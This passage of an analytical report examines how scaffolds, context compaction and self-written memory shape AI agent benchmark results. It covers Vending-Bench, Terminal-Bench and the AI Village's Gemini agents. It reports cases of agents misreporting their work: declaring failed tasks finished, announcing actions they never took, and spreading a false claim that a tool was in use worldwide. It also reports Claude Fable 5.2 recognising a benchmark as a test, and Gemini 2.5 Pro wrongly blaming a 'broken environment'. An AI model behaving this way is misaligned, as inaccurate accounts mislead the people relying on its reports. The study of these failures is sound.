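| openJiuwen | 41 | 54 | −13 |
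| DeepSeek Harness | 35 | 52 | −17 |
| Pi | 30 | 60 | −30 |

Claude's lead over GPT shifts by 38 points between OpenHands and Pi. Li and colleagues ran each task only once per combination, so they could not measure how much of this shift is due to chance. Its standard error is about 12 points, by a rough calculation from the number of tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. On the other two benchmarks, Claude also does best relative to GPT in OpenHands and worst in Pi, though the shifts are much smaller.

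### When the scaffold hardly matters

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, got a very different result. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, another set of command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per task. Qwen solved 48 percent in the Goose scaffold and 50 percent in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38 percent in Goose and 46 percent in the other two. Changing the scaffold changed Qwen's score by at most 2 percentage points and MiniMax's by at most 8.

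This result is weak evidence that scaffolds make no difference. The 8-point gap comes from 50 tasks with one attempt at each, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 18 points, so the true effect could be quite large.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, have better evidence because they also reran the same model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On 45 hard software bugs, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same combination also changed 13 percent.

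On a larger set of about 445 bugs, eight of twelve comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Among the exceptions, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it does not continue responses that hit the length limit. But it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard bugs.

Many published scaffold effects come from single runs. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which the results of ten reruns of an unchanged setup varied by up to 6 points, so the smaller published effects may be noise, though a 38-point shift is much larger than that variation.

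### What a scaffold costs

Scaffolds differ more reliably in token use than in success rate. Vats and Golev's agents used 28,000 to 37,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.1 to 1.5 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many.

The true gap is probably smaller. Goose's total with Qwen averages only about 750 tokens per turn, but a scaffold normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far every turn, which should take considerably more. Goose reports only a single total, and Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token counting may contribute to the gap.

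Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its token counts and the vendor's list prices. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest, while for another it cost three to four times as much. Higher spending did not reliably improve results. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra solved 60 percent of tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task, and 52 percent in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task. Claude Opus 5 solved 30 percent in Pi at $20.28 per task.

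On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini in planner-then-executor was both the cheapest of Starace's combinations, at $0.23 per correct answer, and the most accurate. The most expensive was Claude Sonnet in Planner-Actor-Rater, at $1.20. The two differ in scaffold as well as model, so an observer would need to check the scaffold before attributing a Claude agent's high cost to the model.

### Why the studies disagree

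Whether a scaffold changes the ranking of models depends mostly on how much the models differ in ability. Even a modest scaffold effect decides the order when they are nearly equal, but rarely when they are very unequal. Liu and Han ran four models on their larger set of bugs and got the same ranking in all three scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93 to 95 percent, and the weakest Qwen model scored 67 to 72 percent. They also cite the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models with one scaffold. That is the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result, but it doesn't refute their thesis, which covers only models of similar ability.

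Results also depend on which scaffolds are compared. Liu and Han compared widely used, working scaffolds, while Zhang and colleagues included one without retries. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared a specialist scaffold with a generalist one on the kind of task the specialist was built for. Sometimes a scaffold scores low because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. In one study that Liu and Han cite, a scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

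Whether weaker or stronger models benefit more from a complex scaffold can depend on the task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in a simple and a complex scaffold. The complex scaffold mostly helped weaker models when the task was to repair a specific bug. When the task was to build or use a whole software repository, stronger models benefited more, presumably because only they could handle the added complexity. This may explain why Opus was the Claude model most sensitive to the scaffold on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive.

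The Village has leading models compete on open-ended goals. If these results carry over, the scaffold should affect rankings under these conditions.

### Whether failures follow the scaffold

Most claims about the Village concern how agents behave when things go badly, which success rates don't measure. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of scaffolds that rewrite their own code, claims that an agent's main failure modes, such as quitting before testing its work or repeating failed commands, depend on the scaffold's design, not the model family. If so, many of the personalities that observers attribute to model families would come from the scaffold. The survey cites Vats and Golev, and Li and colleagues, in this passage.

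Vats and Golev used a script to sort each run into one category. With 50 runs per column, they got:

| Outcome | Goose, Qwen | Goose, MiniMax | OpenCode, Qwen | OpenCode, MiniMax | OpenHands, Qwen | OpenHands, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 23 | 17 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Stopped | 20 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Declared finished but failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Out of time | 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
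| Out of turns | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Hung or crashed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Setup error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The solved counts are slightly below the pass rates because the script checks for errors first, so a run that passed its tests but also raised an error counts as an error.)

Vats and Golev see a "fingerprint" for each scaffold that appears with both models. In their reading, agents in Goose stop when stuck, agents in OpenHands accept wrong solutions or run out of turns, and agents in OpenCode idle until time runs out.

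Part of this pattern comes from the categories. OpenCode had no turn limit in this setup, so its agents could not run out of turns. The "declared finished" category requires a completion signal that the script recognizes. No failed run in Goose or OpenCode falls into it, probably because those scaffolds don't send one. If so, a Goose agent that wrongly announced success in plain text would count as having merely stopped.

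Merging the two categories gives 20 and 15 runs for Goose, 15 and 16 for OpenCode, and 9 and 9 for OpenHands. Agents in OpenHands still stop on their own less often, so some effect of the scaffold remains, but the contrast between honest quitting in Goose and overconfidence in OpenHands disappears.

The evidence on idling is better. With both models, agents in OpenCode averaged about two turns per task in which they neither changed a file nor issued a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in Goose. But the models also differed within Goose, where MiniMax ran out of turns eight times and Qwen once. And a test of two models, neither of them a Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok model, is very weak evidence that the family doesn't matter.

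Li and colleagues found in the logs that OpenHands had ended 55 runs because the agent kept repeating the same failing action. In 48 of them, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was resending the same malformed edit. Other models rarely got stuck this way in OpenHands, and Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. This doesn't fit the survey's wording, because the loop depended on both Kimi and OpenHands's editing tool.

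In another case, Kimi started an image editor from the command line without telling it to quit, so the command never returned. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the problem and passed the task. Anyone who saw only the Pi run might conclude that Kimi freezes when a task gets difficult. GPT-6 Astra was less exposed to this problem because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi.

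*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.7 in 400 attempts per scaffold on ClawMark, a benchmark of simulated office work. In 40.5 percent of attempts with the Pi scaffold, the model's reasoning included a stated intention to act, but its response contained no action or text. The rate was 6.75 percent with Codex and zero with OpenCode and DeepAgents.

In *When Agents Fail*, Kimi's average score was 70 out of 100 in OpenCode, the highest of the three models tested there, and 12 in Pi, the lowest. The other two models did reasonably well in both scaffolds, so neither Kimi nor Pi is solely responsible for the drop. In some Pi attempts, Kimi announced actions but didn't take them. These missing actions don't fully explain its low score, because attempts without them scored almost as badly. The paper counts them only for Kimi, so its results don't show whether other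 models have the same problem in Pi.

Starace also found that, on the harder GAIA questions, agents that hit a tool error still reached the right answer 38 percent of the time in ReAct, compared with 57 percent in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51 percent in planner-then-executor. ReAct had different tools, which may account for some of the gap.

The survey's claim is too strong. Scaffolds can create, hide or remove a failure mode, but in the cases with the best logs, the model's habits mattered too.

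### A locked scaffold or a grid

Zhang and colleagues call testing with a single fixed scaffold a *locked protocol* and testing a grid of models and scaffolds a *factorial protocol*. Researchers who use a grid should report how much variation is due to the model, the scaffold, and the interaction between them, along with the number of ranking reversals.

Vending-Bench 2 and Emergence World are close to locked protocols, so their rankings hold only for their own scaffolds. In Li and colleagues' results, a benchmark locked to OpenHands would have put Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, while one locked to Pi would have put Claude far behind. Using each developer's own scaffold wouldn't have settled the matter, because Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two of the three benchmarks but Codex was never GPT's best.

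A factorial design can show whether a model's lead holds when the scaffold changes, at least among the scaffolds tested. The size of the scaffold effect still depends on which scaffolds are included, since adding one bad scaffold increases it. Zhang and colleagues concede there is no agreed measure of how different two scaffolds are.

A grid also needs repeated runs and enough tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a researcher with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

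Neither protocol shows which part of the scaffold is responsible. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes scaffolds along 12 dimensions, and swapping one product for another changes many of them at once. A grid can show that Pi suits GPT-6 Astra better than it suits Claude Opus 5, but not whether command time limits are the reason. To find that out, researchers have to change one component at a time. Hu and colleagues did this with a minimal scaffold and found that structured file tools and helper agents designed for the task gave the most stable improvements.

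### From minutes to months

Nearly all of this evidence comes from bounded tasks. Starace's agents took about two minutes per attempt on the harder questions. Vats and Golev allowed 15 minutes, and even the hardest tasks in Li and colleagues' study had a limit of eight hours. The agents started with no memory of earlier tasks and usually worked alone toward a result that a program could check. Village agents have kept notes for months, and many of their goals have no clear end.

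Nobody knows whether scaffold effects grow or shrink in longer runs. Early mistakes could persist through an agent's notes, but the agent might also have time to work around a problem that would have ruined a 15-minute attempt.

The short tasks barely use the parts of a scaffold that matter most in long runs. Li and colleagues found that openJiuwen had to compress Kimi's history only once in 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks.

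## Context-window limits and compaction

When a long run exceeds the context window, the scaffold removes or condenses old text, and the agent must act without it. A testbed usually sets one limit for all models, but the same limit can hold a week of one model's history and little more than a day of another's.

### Ways to shorten a history

The simplest method is the *sliding window*, used in the original Vending-Bench. Before each step, the scaffold keeps only the newest messages that fit within the limit, so the agent loses a little of its message history at every step.

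With *trimming*, the scaffold lets the history grow until it reaches the limit, then removes a block of it at once. It may delete the oldest messages or shorten only the bulky ones, usually tool results. indepth.dev's *context assembly strategies* points out that tool results can make up a large part of a coding agent's context. After trimming, the agent may still see that it opened a file, but only the first few lines of the contents. It can often open the file again.

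With *summarization*, the scaffold replaces the old history with a summary written by a model, usually the one running the agent. The summary can cover the whole run, but it loses detail, and any mistake in it stays in the context after the evidence against that mistake has been removed.

Suppose a supplier emails on day 3 to offer cola at 95 cents a can for orders of at least 200. With a sliding window, the agent has the exact offer until the email leaves the window, and then has only its own notes. Trimming may leave only a record that the supplier wrote. Summarization may keep the fact that the supplier is cheap but drop the minimum order.

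The machine-written summary of Vending-Bench 2 mentions automatic trimming, while Andon Labs refers to "compactions". That term can mean trimming or summarization, so it is unclear how much of the old text survives in some form.

### What one limit does to different models

In a hypothetical example using the 69,000-token window reported for Vending-Bench 2, a model that adds 1,000 tokens per step keeps its last 69 steps in context, while one that adds 5,000 keeps about 14. If both take ten steps per simulated day, the first has about a week of history in context and the second less than a day and a half. If a delivery takes three days, the second model's order is no longer in its context when the goods arrive.

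Summarization reduces this but doesn't remove it. Suppose the scaffold condenses everything to 9,000 tokens whenever the window fills, leaving room for 60,000 new ones. Over 3,000 steps, the first model goes through 50 compactions and the second through 250, and any of them can lose or distort a fact.

A common token limit therefore produces an interaction between model and scaffold.

Models fill a context window at different speeds. One may reason at greater length before acting, write longer emails or read more of them. Tokenization also differs between developers, so the same email can take up more of the window for one model than for another.

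The 2025 Vending-Bench paper by Backlund and Petersson reports how long agents took to fill a 30,000-token context window. Gemini 1.5 Flash took 9 simulated days on average, while Gemini 2.0 Pro took 111. Both are Gemini models, so model family can't explain the difference. Some of it probably reflects how much the agents did each day, since an agent that mostly waits adds little text.

There is still a case for a common token limit, because tokens cost money and a model that can run a shop in few words is less expensive to use. But someone who wants to know which model makes better business decisions might prefer to give each one the same number of days of history, and the two rules could produce different rankings.

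### The 2025 window tests

Backlund and Petersson also tested window size directly by running GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, five times each with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse. The mix of tools was about the same in all three setups, so the agents with small windows didn't make up for the lost text by using their note-taking tools more.

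A larger window preserves more of the past but gives the model more to read at every step. Backlund and Petersson suggest that models generally perform worse with more context. A 2025 technical report by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, supports this. In its tests, performance fell unevenly as the input grew, even on deliberately simple tasks. The best window size may therefore differ between models.

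The Vending-Bench result is weak evidence, especially about the models of late 2026. It comes from one old model, and only two of the five runs in the standard setup ended with more than the agent started with, so one more lucky run could change the average a great deal.

The same paper asks whether agents break down because their window is full. For each of nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which the 30,000-token window filled with the average day on which sales stopped:

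| Model | Window full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. According to the paper's abstract, the lack of a clear correlation suggests that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits.

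That correlation depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation among the other eight is about 0.81. The higher figure doesn't prove that filling the window causes mistakes, because an agent that does a lot each simulated day will fill its window on an early date and may also make its first serious mistake early.

A correlation across model averages can't show what happens within a run. Suppose model A's window fills on day 20 in one run and day 40 in another, and its sales stop 50 days later each time, on days 70 and 90. Model B's window fills on days 50 and 70, and its sales stop five days later, on days 55 and 75. For each model, sales last 20 days longer when the window fills 20 days later. But the averages show the opposite relationship, because model B's window fills later than model A's (day 60 against day 30) and its sales stop earlier (day 65 against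 day 80).

Backlund and Petersson also argue that if long inputs caused the trouble, sales should decline while the window is filling up, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full. This is reasonable evidence against long input as the sole cause, but not against forgetting, which starts only when the window is full and old text drops out. One would expect an agent that has lost something important to fail some time after that point.

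The logs are more informative than the correlation. In the failures Backlund and Petersson describe, an agent typically sees the expected delivery date, assumes in the morning that the goods have arrived, gets an error when it tries to stock them, and then goes off on a tangent. Misreading a delivery date isn't forgetting, so the paper's conclusion may well be right for these early models. A proper test would check within each run whether the agent's mistakes concerned facts that had already left the window.

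### Which models earn the most

The claim that some model families earn more than others when running shops is a good test case, because the profits come from very long runs in which every model has the same context-window limit.

In the original benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average net worth of $2,218, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at $907 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at $594. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the same family, ended with $373, which was less than it started with and less than both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash had at the end.

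Models from three families have led Vending-Bench 2 in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 held the record in June. By early August, Claude Opus 5 had taken it with $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard with $15,515. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the latest ranking, from mid-November, with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, but no result for it appears to be public.

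These are the average final balances of some recent versions:

| Family | Versions and balances |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 4 Carbon $16,484 |
| GPT | 6 Astra $15,515; 6 Sol $14,428; 5.6 Sol $9,619; 5.5 $7,524; 5.6 Terra $7,343 |
| Claude | Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Fable 5.2 $9,628; Opus 5.5 $9,235; Opus 4.6 $8,018; Fable 5.1 $5,422 |
| Grok | 4.7 $10,537; 4.6 $9,047; 4.5 $3,887; 4.3 $35 |

The best Gemini model and the best Grok model are about $5,900 apart, while the Grok versions alone span more than $10,000. A comparison of families would have ranked Claude as the best shopkeeper in June and GPT in September. Some differences between adjacent ranks mean little, since the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is much smaller than the spread across runs of either.

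All of these models earned far less than the approximately $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn in the year, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI. That estimate is roughly four times what Gemini 4 Carbon made.

Profit in the simulated shop also isn't a reliable measure of general ability. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on both its coding index (70 to 67) and its intelligence index (by 5 points). Yet in Andon Labs' shop, Fable 5.1 made about a third as much profit as Astra. Something about the shop, the scaffold or the way Fable approaches the task must explain the difference.

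新智元's account of Fable 5.2 offers some possible reasons for the model's poor result. According to Andon Labs, the model recognized the benchmark and recalled details from the original paper, such as each product's price elasticity and reference price. It suspected that suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints were part of a test. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40 percent more than necessary for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of earlier events. Andon Labs said excessive caution explained only part of the poor result.

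According to Andon Labs, the best performers find good prices and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. Both would presumably be harder for a model that has to reconstruct its situation after every compaction. But a model that negotiates badly would earn little no matter how much of its history it could see, so the leaderboard alone can't show whether low earnings come from compaction or from poor negotiation.

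### Opus 4.8 at two levels of effort

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. In May 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 on running a shop and found that it did worse with more reasoning effort (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

At "Max" effort, Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

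Surprised by the result, Andon Labs reran the benchmark at other effort levels. At "High", one of the lower settings, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs then found that Opus 4.8 at Max used about five times as many reasoning tokens as either Opus 4.8 at High or Opus 4.7 at Max. It also went through more than twice as many compactions.

Andon Labs hypothesizes that the extra reasoning fills the context window sooner, so the scaffold compacts more often and the agent loses track of its past. This explanation works only if reasoning tokens keep counting toward the limit, but a scaffold can delete a model's reasoning as soon as the model acts and keep only the action and its result.

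The token counts suggest that the reasoning does count. Suppose that at High each step adds *r* tokens of reasoning and *a* tokens of everything else. At Max it adds 5*r* + *a*. If the number of steps is the same, the number of compactions grows by a factor of

(*a* + 5*r*) / (*a* + *r*)

This equals 2 when *r* is a third of *a*, meaning that reasoning makes up a quarter of the new text at High. That share is plausible. If the scaffold deleted all the reasoning after each step, the factor would stay close to 1 unless something else had grown too. The constant rewriting of notes could have, so the answer is probably yes, but this is an inference from Andon Labs' explanation and figures.

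The hypothesis fits some of the symptoms better than others. An agent that keeps losing track of what it has done would be expected to write duplicate notes and leave its machine empty, but paying $9,000 for a membership looks more like bad judgment. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 also priced its Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning", which a model can do without forgetting anything.

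Compaction alone cannot explain the earnings gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at Max. Opus 4.7 at Max used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 at High, so reasoning should have filled their context windows at about the same rate, yet Opus 4.7 earned more. Compaction may still account for much of the difference between Max and High.

A more mundane explanation for that difference is that thinking costs money in the simulation. According to the machine-written summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the prompt sets a price of $100 per million output tokens. If a run at High used 2 million reasoning tokens and one at Max used 10 million, the Max agent would pay $800 more even if its decisions were no worse.

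It is hard to work out how large this charge is in practice. Andon Labs states that a model averages 60 to 100 million tokens "in output" per run, which would cost at least $6,000, more than many models earn. GPT-6 Astra can't have produced that many. Its runs cost $810 at list prices, and Artificial Analysis gives its price as $50 per million output tokens, so it wrote at most about 16 million. The larger figure probably includes text that models reread at each step. The token charge probably has a modest effect on most models, but it would matter more for one that reasons five times as much.

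Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.7 at every effort level, and that its runs all fell within roughly the same range whatever the effort level. If more effort always led to more compactions, and more compactions to lower profits, Fable 5 should have earned more at the lower settings.

Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on how much Fable 5 reasoned. Its reasoning may have grown less with effort than Opus 4.8's, in which case the number of compactions would hardly have changed. It may also have had a different weakness that kept profits low however often the scaffold compacted its history. Fable 5's results do at least show that lowering the effort doesn't always fix a Claude model's shop.

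A direct test would vary the effort level and the context window separately. Researchers could run Opus 4.8 at High with a window small enough to cause as many compactions as at Max. If its profits fell to the Max level, compaction would be the likely cause. They could also run it at Max with a much larger window, or with its old reasoning deleted. No such experiment appears to be public.

The episode also complicates the idea of testing all models at the same effort. Both Opus versions ran at the Max setting, yet one reasoned five times as much as the other. Effort labels from different developers are even less comparable. On coding tasks, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scaffold, Codex, and a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5. (The second comparison appears to mix scaffolds, since Opus 5 ran in Claude Code.) If Astra is equally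 brief when running a shop, the context window covers much more of its past, which may explain some of its lead in profits. This would be a real advantage in Andon Labs' scaffold, but it might shrink in one with a larger window.

### Shortening old tool results

Since nobody has varied compaction in a shop with current models, the best controlled evidence comes from coding. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one scaffold on the same model and tasks. The control configuration gives the model the full conversation in order. The other keeps the same record but mechanically shortens older tool results as the window fills, and also reacts when the agent repeats itself or stalls.

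The main test used 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a context window of only 20,480 tokens and a limit of eight minutes per attempt. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 (25 to 43 percent of tasks). The average share of failing software tests that the agent got to pass rose from 28 to 49 percent. The same configuration, without retuning, also improved both measures for three other models with different designs.

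With a wide context window, the new configuration lost most of its advantage. The two configurations produced similar results on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, though the new one still did better on FeatureBench, a third coding benchmark. This is consistent with the new configuration helping mainly by freeing up space, which matters less when the window is wide.

All four models improved, but the gain can't be attributed to compaction alone because the response to stalled work changed at the same time. A wordy model should benefit more than a terse one because it fills the same context window faster, but the headline results don't establish that.

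The results also don't transfer directly to agents that run simulated shops. A coding agent whose scaffold has cut an old file listing can list the files again and get the same answer. A shop agent can look up its current stock, but it can't retrieve its reasons for choosing a supplier in March from the simulation.

### Do other shops produce the same ranking?

If a model family really is better at running shops, it should also do well in shops that other people built. *MerchantBench* simulates an online store for 365 days, using 98,843 real product records. The agent has 26 tools for finding products, setting prices, tracking orders and managing cash. Some consequences, such as refunds, bad reviews and penalties, arrive long after an order is placed, so the agent has to connect them with decisions that may no longer be in its context window.

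The study tested eight models in two scaffolds over 48 runs, or three per combination if the runs were evenly divided. The best combination ended with 27.3 percent of the average net assets of human participants. The abstract doesn't name the model behind that result or rank the families, so it neither supports nor contradicts the ranking in Vending-Bench 2.

Some of the failures resemble those in Andon Labs' shops. Agents gradually stopped acting, paid attention to fewer parts of the business, failed to respond to delayed feedback, or reinforced false assumptions through their memory. In 2025, Backlund and Petersson had also found that every model used far fewer tools per day after about day 120. A similar decline in two separately built simulations suggests that the problem isn't specific to one scaffold, but it doesn't show which model families it affects most.

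Andon Labs' own real-world test, Make Me a Million-Bench, shows how much a ranking by profit depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money by the end of that time. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It spent $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing.

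## Memory that agents write for themselves

Once an agent's context window fills up, much of what it retains is what it chose to write down, and those notes can be wrong. If a Village agent saves a false note to its memory file, it reads the note as fact the next day.

Self-written memory is a serious rival explanation for the claim that Gemini agents despair. The best-known case is a single instance of one version, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That instance may have had a few weeks of setbacks in 2025 and then kept rereading its notes about them.

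### How a note turns into a belief

*Belief Memory* (2026), a paper on agents that have to act on incomplete information, gives a simple example. An online service times out several times. The agent knows only that this happened on a particular day for an unknown reason, but it writes down that the service failed. In later sessions it reads the note and avoids the service, so it never finds out whether the outage has ended.

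Summarizing makes this worse because it tends to leave out the doubt attached to a conclusion. Kozobarich observes that a Village agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its log of actions. After several rounds of summarizing, only a line such as "that issue has been resolved" may remain, with no record of how sure the agent was. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term *memory drift* for the way an agent's stored knowledge gradually diverges from the truth.

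Drift isn't specific to Gemini, and it can make things look better than they are. In Thing of Things' interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky describes a charity that politely turned down a tool the agents had built. The agent that got the email, a Claude Opus model as far as Tekofsky remembers, noted that the charity had reviewed the tool and thanked the agents. Some twenty emails later, the agents were telling other charities that the tool was in use worldwide.

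An agent's memory file shapes what it believes, which affects whether it tries to recover information lost to the context limit. An agent that loses a supplier's address can look for it again, but it has no reason to if it has written in its notes that the supplier is a fraud.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) separates the two problems by giving a model all the evidence it needs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still answered 36 of 306 questions wrongly. AI judges attributed 16 of those errors to misunderstanding the current state, a problem that a larger context window would not have helped with. Human annotators tended to find fewer such cases.

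*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) tested how strongly stored memories affect behavior. Eight models received either neutral memories or memories reflecting a trait such as impatience or thrift, then did tasks where the trait should have made no difference. They chose worse tool settings 5 to 12 percent of the time with neutral memories and 38 to 83 percent of the time with biased ones. All eight models changed their behavior, so a memory file can give any of them something like a personality. The wide range with biased memories also suggests that model and memory interact, with the same kind of bias affecting some models much more than others.

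### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the broken buttons

The Village's contest to run the most profitable merchandise store began on day 86, in late June 2025. *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is Gemini 2.5 Pro's account of the contest, with corrections by the Village's staff. Gemini reported a "Publish" button that didn't respond, a drawing program that opened whenever it tried to continue, and a home folder it couldn't reach. Then its terminal, browser and email seemed to break.

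According to the staff, most of these bugs were Gemini's own mistakes. It clicked in the wrong places, filled in fields incorrectly and blamed the system. (Why it misclicked so often is a question about its action interface.) But its terminal did have one real fault, so its belief that something was broken had some basis.

On day 99, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". In the plea, which Carrigan quotes in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*, Gemini called itself "completely isolated" and blamed "a fundamentally broken environment". In fact, it had already emailed the help desk and ignored the reply. The next day, two staff members told Gemini that it was misclicking and restarted its computer. Gemini then sold four items for a profit of $22.

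In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky explains why such a correction tends not to last. An agent that has recorded 37 interface errors will expect the next misclick to be the 38th. When a human explains that the interface is fine, that adds one line to a file with 38 entries that contradict it, and the agent then has to summarize the whole file. The figures seem to be illustrative rather than exact. Gemini's memory file later included reminders not to get discouraged or blame technical problems. Gemini became more persistent, but it kept reporting broken interfaces and convinced other agents that they were broken.

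Tekofsky's review of 2025 raises the obvious question: "Would a fresh Gemini instance develop the same pattern, or was this path-dependent?"

A toy model shows why one instance can't answer the question. Suppose an agent logs each failed click as either "bug" or "my mistake", and the probability of each label equals its share of the entries already in the file. With 37 "bug" entries and one "my mistake" entry, the agent will label the next failure a bug with probability 37/38, or about 97 percent.

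Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. If the file starts with one entry of each kind, the long-run share of bug entries is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so five instances of the same model could end up with five different characters. Now suppose the model's training has the same effect as starting the file with ten bug entries and one "my mistake" entry. Then more than 99 percent of instances end up logging most of their failures as bugs. A single agent that blames its computer is compatible with both cases, but running several fresh instances would soon distinguish them.

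### Corrections that wore off

Gemini 2.5 Pro is still in the Village, and humans or other agents have corrected it at least twice more. In December 2025, the Village's director explained that most of the reported bugs were user error. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Gemini recorded the event in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation" and wrote that its many named failures were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

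By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming proof of an intelligent adversary in the system. This time the staff asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* says they needed nine minutes. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), an AI-written summary of the same day, says two simple tests led Gemini to formally retract its theory: a download worked, and a simulated software installation finished without network errors.

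The AI Village post says the retraction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, and that Gemini now blamed bugs instead of an adversary. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile updated in November 2026, says the retraction "didn't hold for long" and that Gemini still blames its tools before checking them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the profile's summary and warns of possible inaccuracies. Both accounts could be true if Gemini gradually dropped the theory of an adversary but kept its habit of blaming the system.

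These relapses are evidence that one unlucky contest doesn't explain everything. If old notes were the only cause, a correction in the memory file should have ended the problem. But Gemini also kept misclicking, so new failures supported the old belief, and nobody wiped the file and started again.

Gemini's despair seems to have faded more than its habit of taking working systems to be broken. In November 2026, the memory file described Gemini's public failures as the beginning of its engineering career. When Gemini heard a rumor that its model might be withdrawn, it wrote what the profile calls a "serene farewell". The claim about Gemini agents therefore combines two habits, expressing despair and taking working systems to be broken, which may have different causes.

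### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1

Gemini 3 Pro joined the Village in late 2025 with its own memory file and, according to Tekofsky, "persists through setbacks without expressing distress". It had the same developer and general setup as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this is direct evidence that despair is not a trait of the whole Gemini family.

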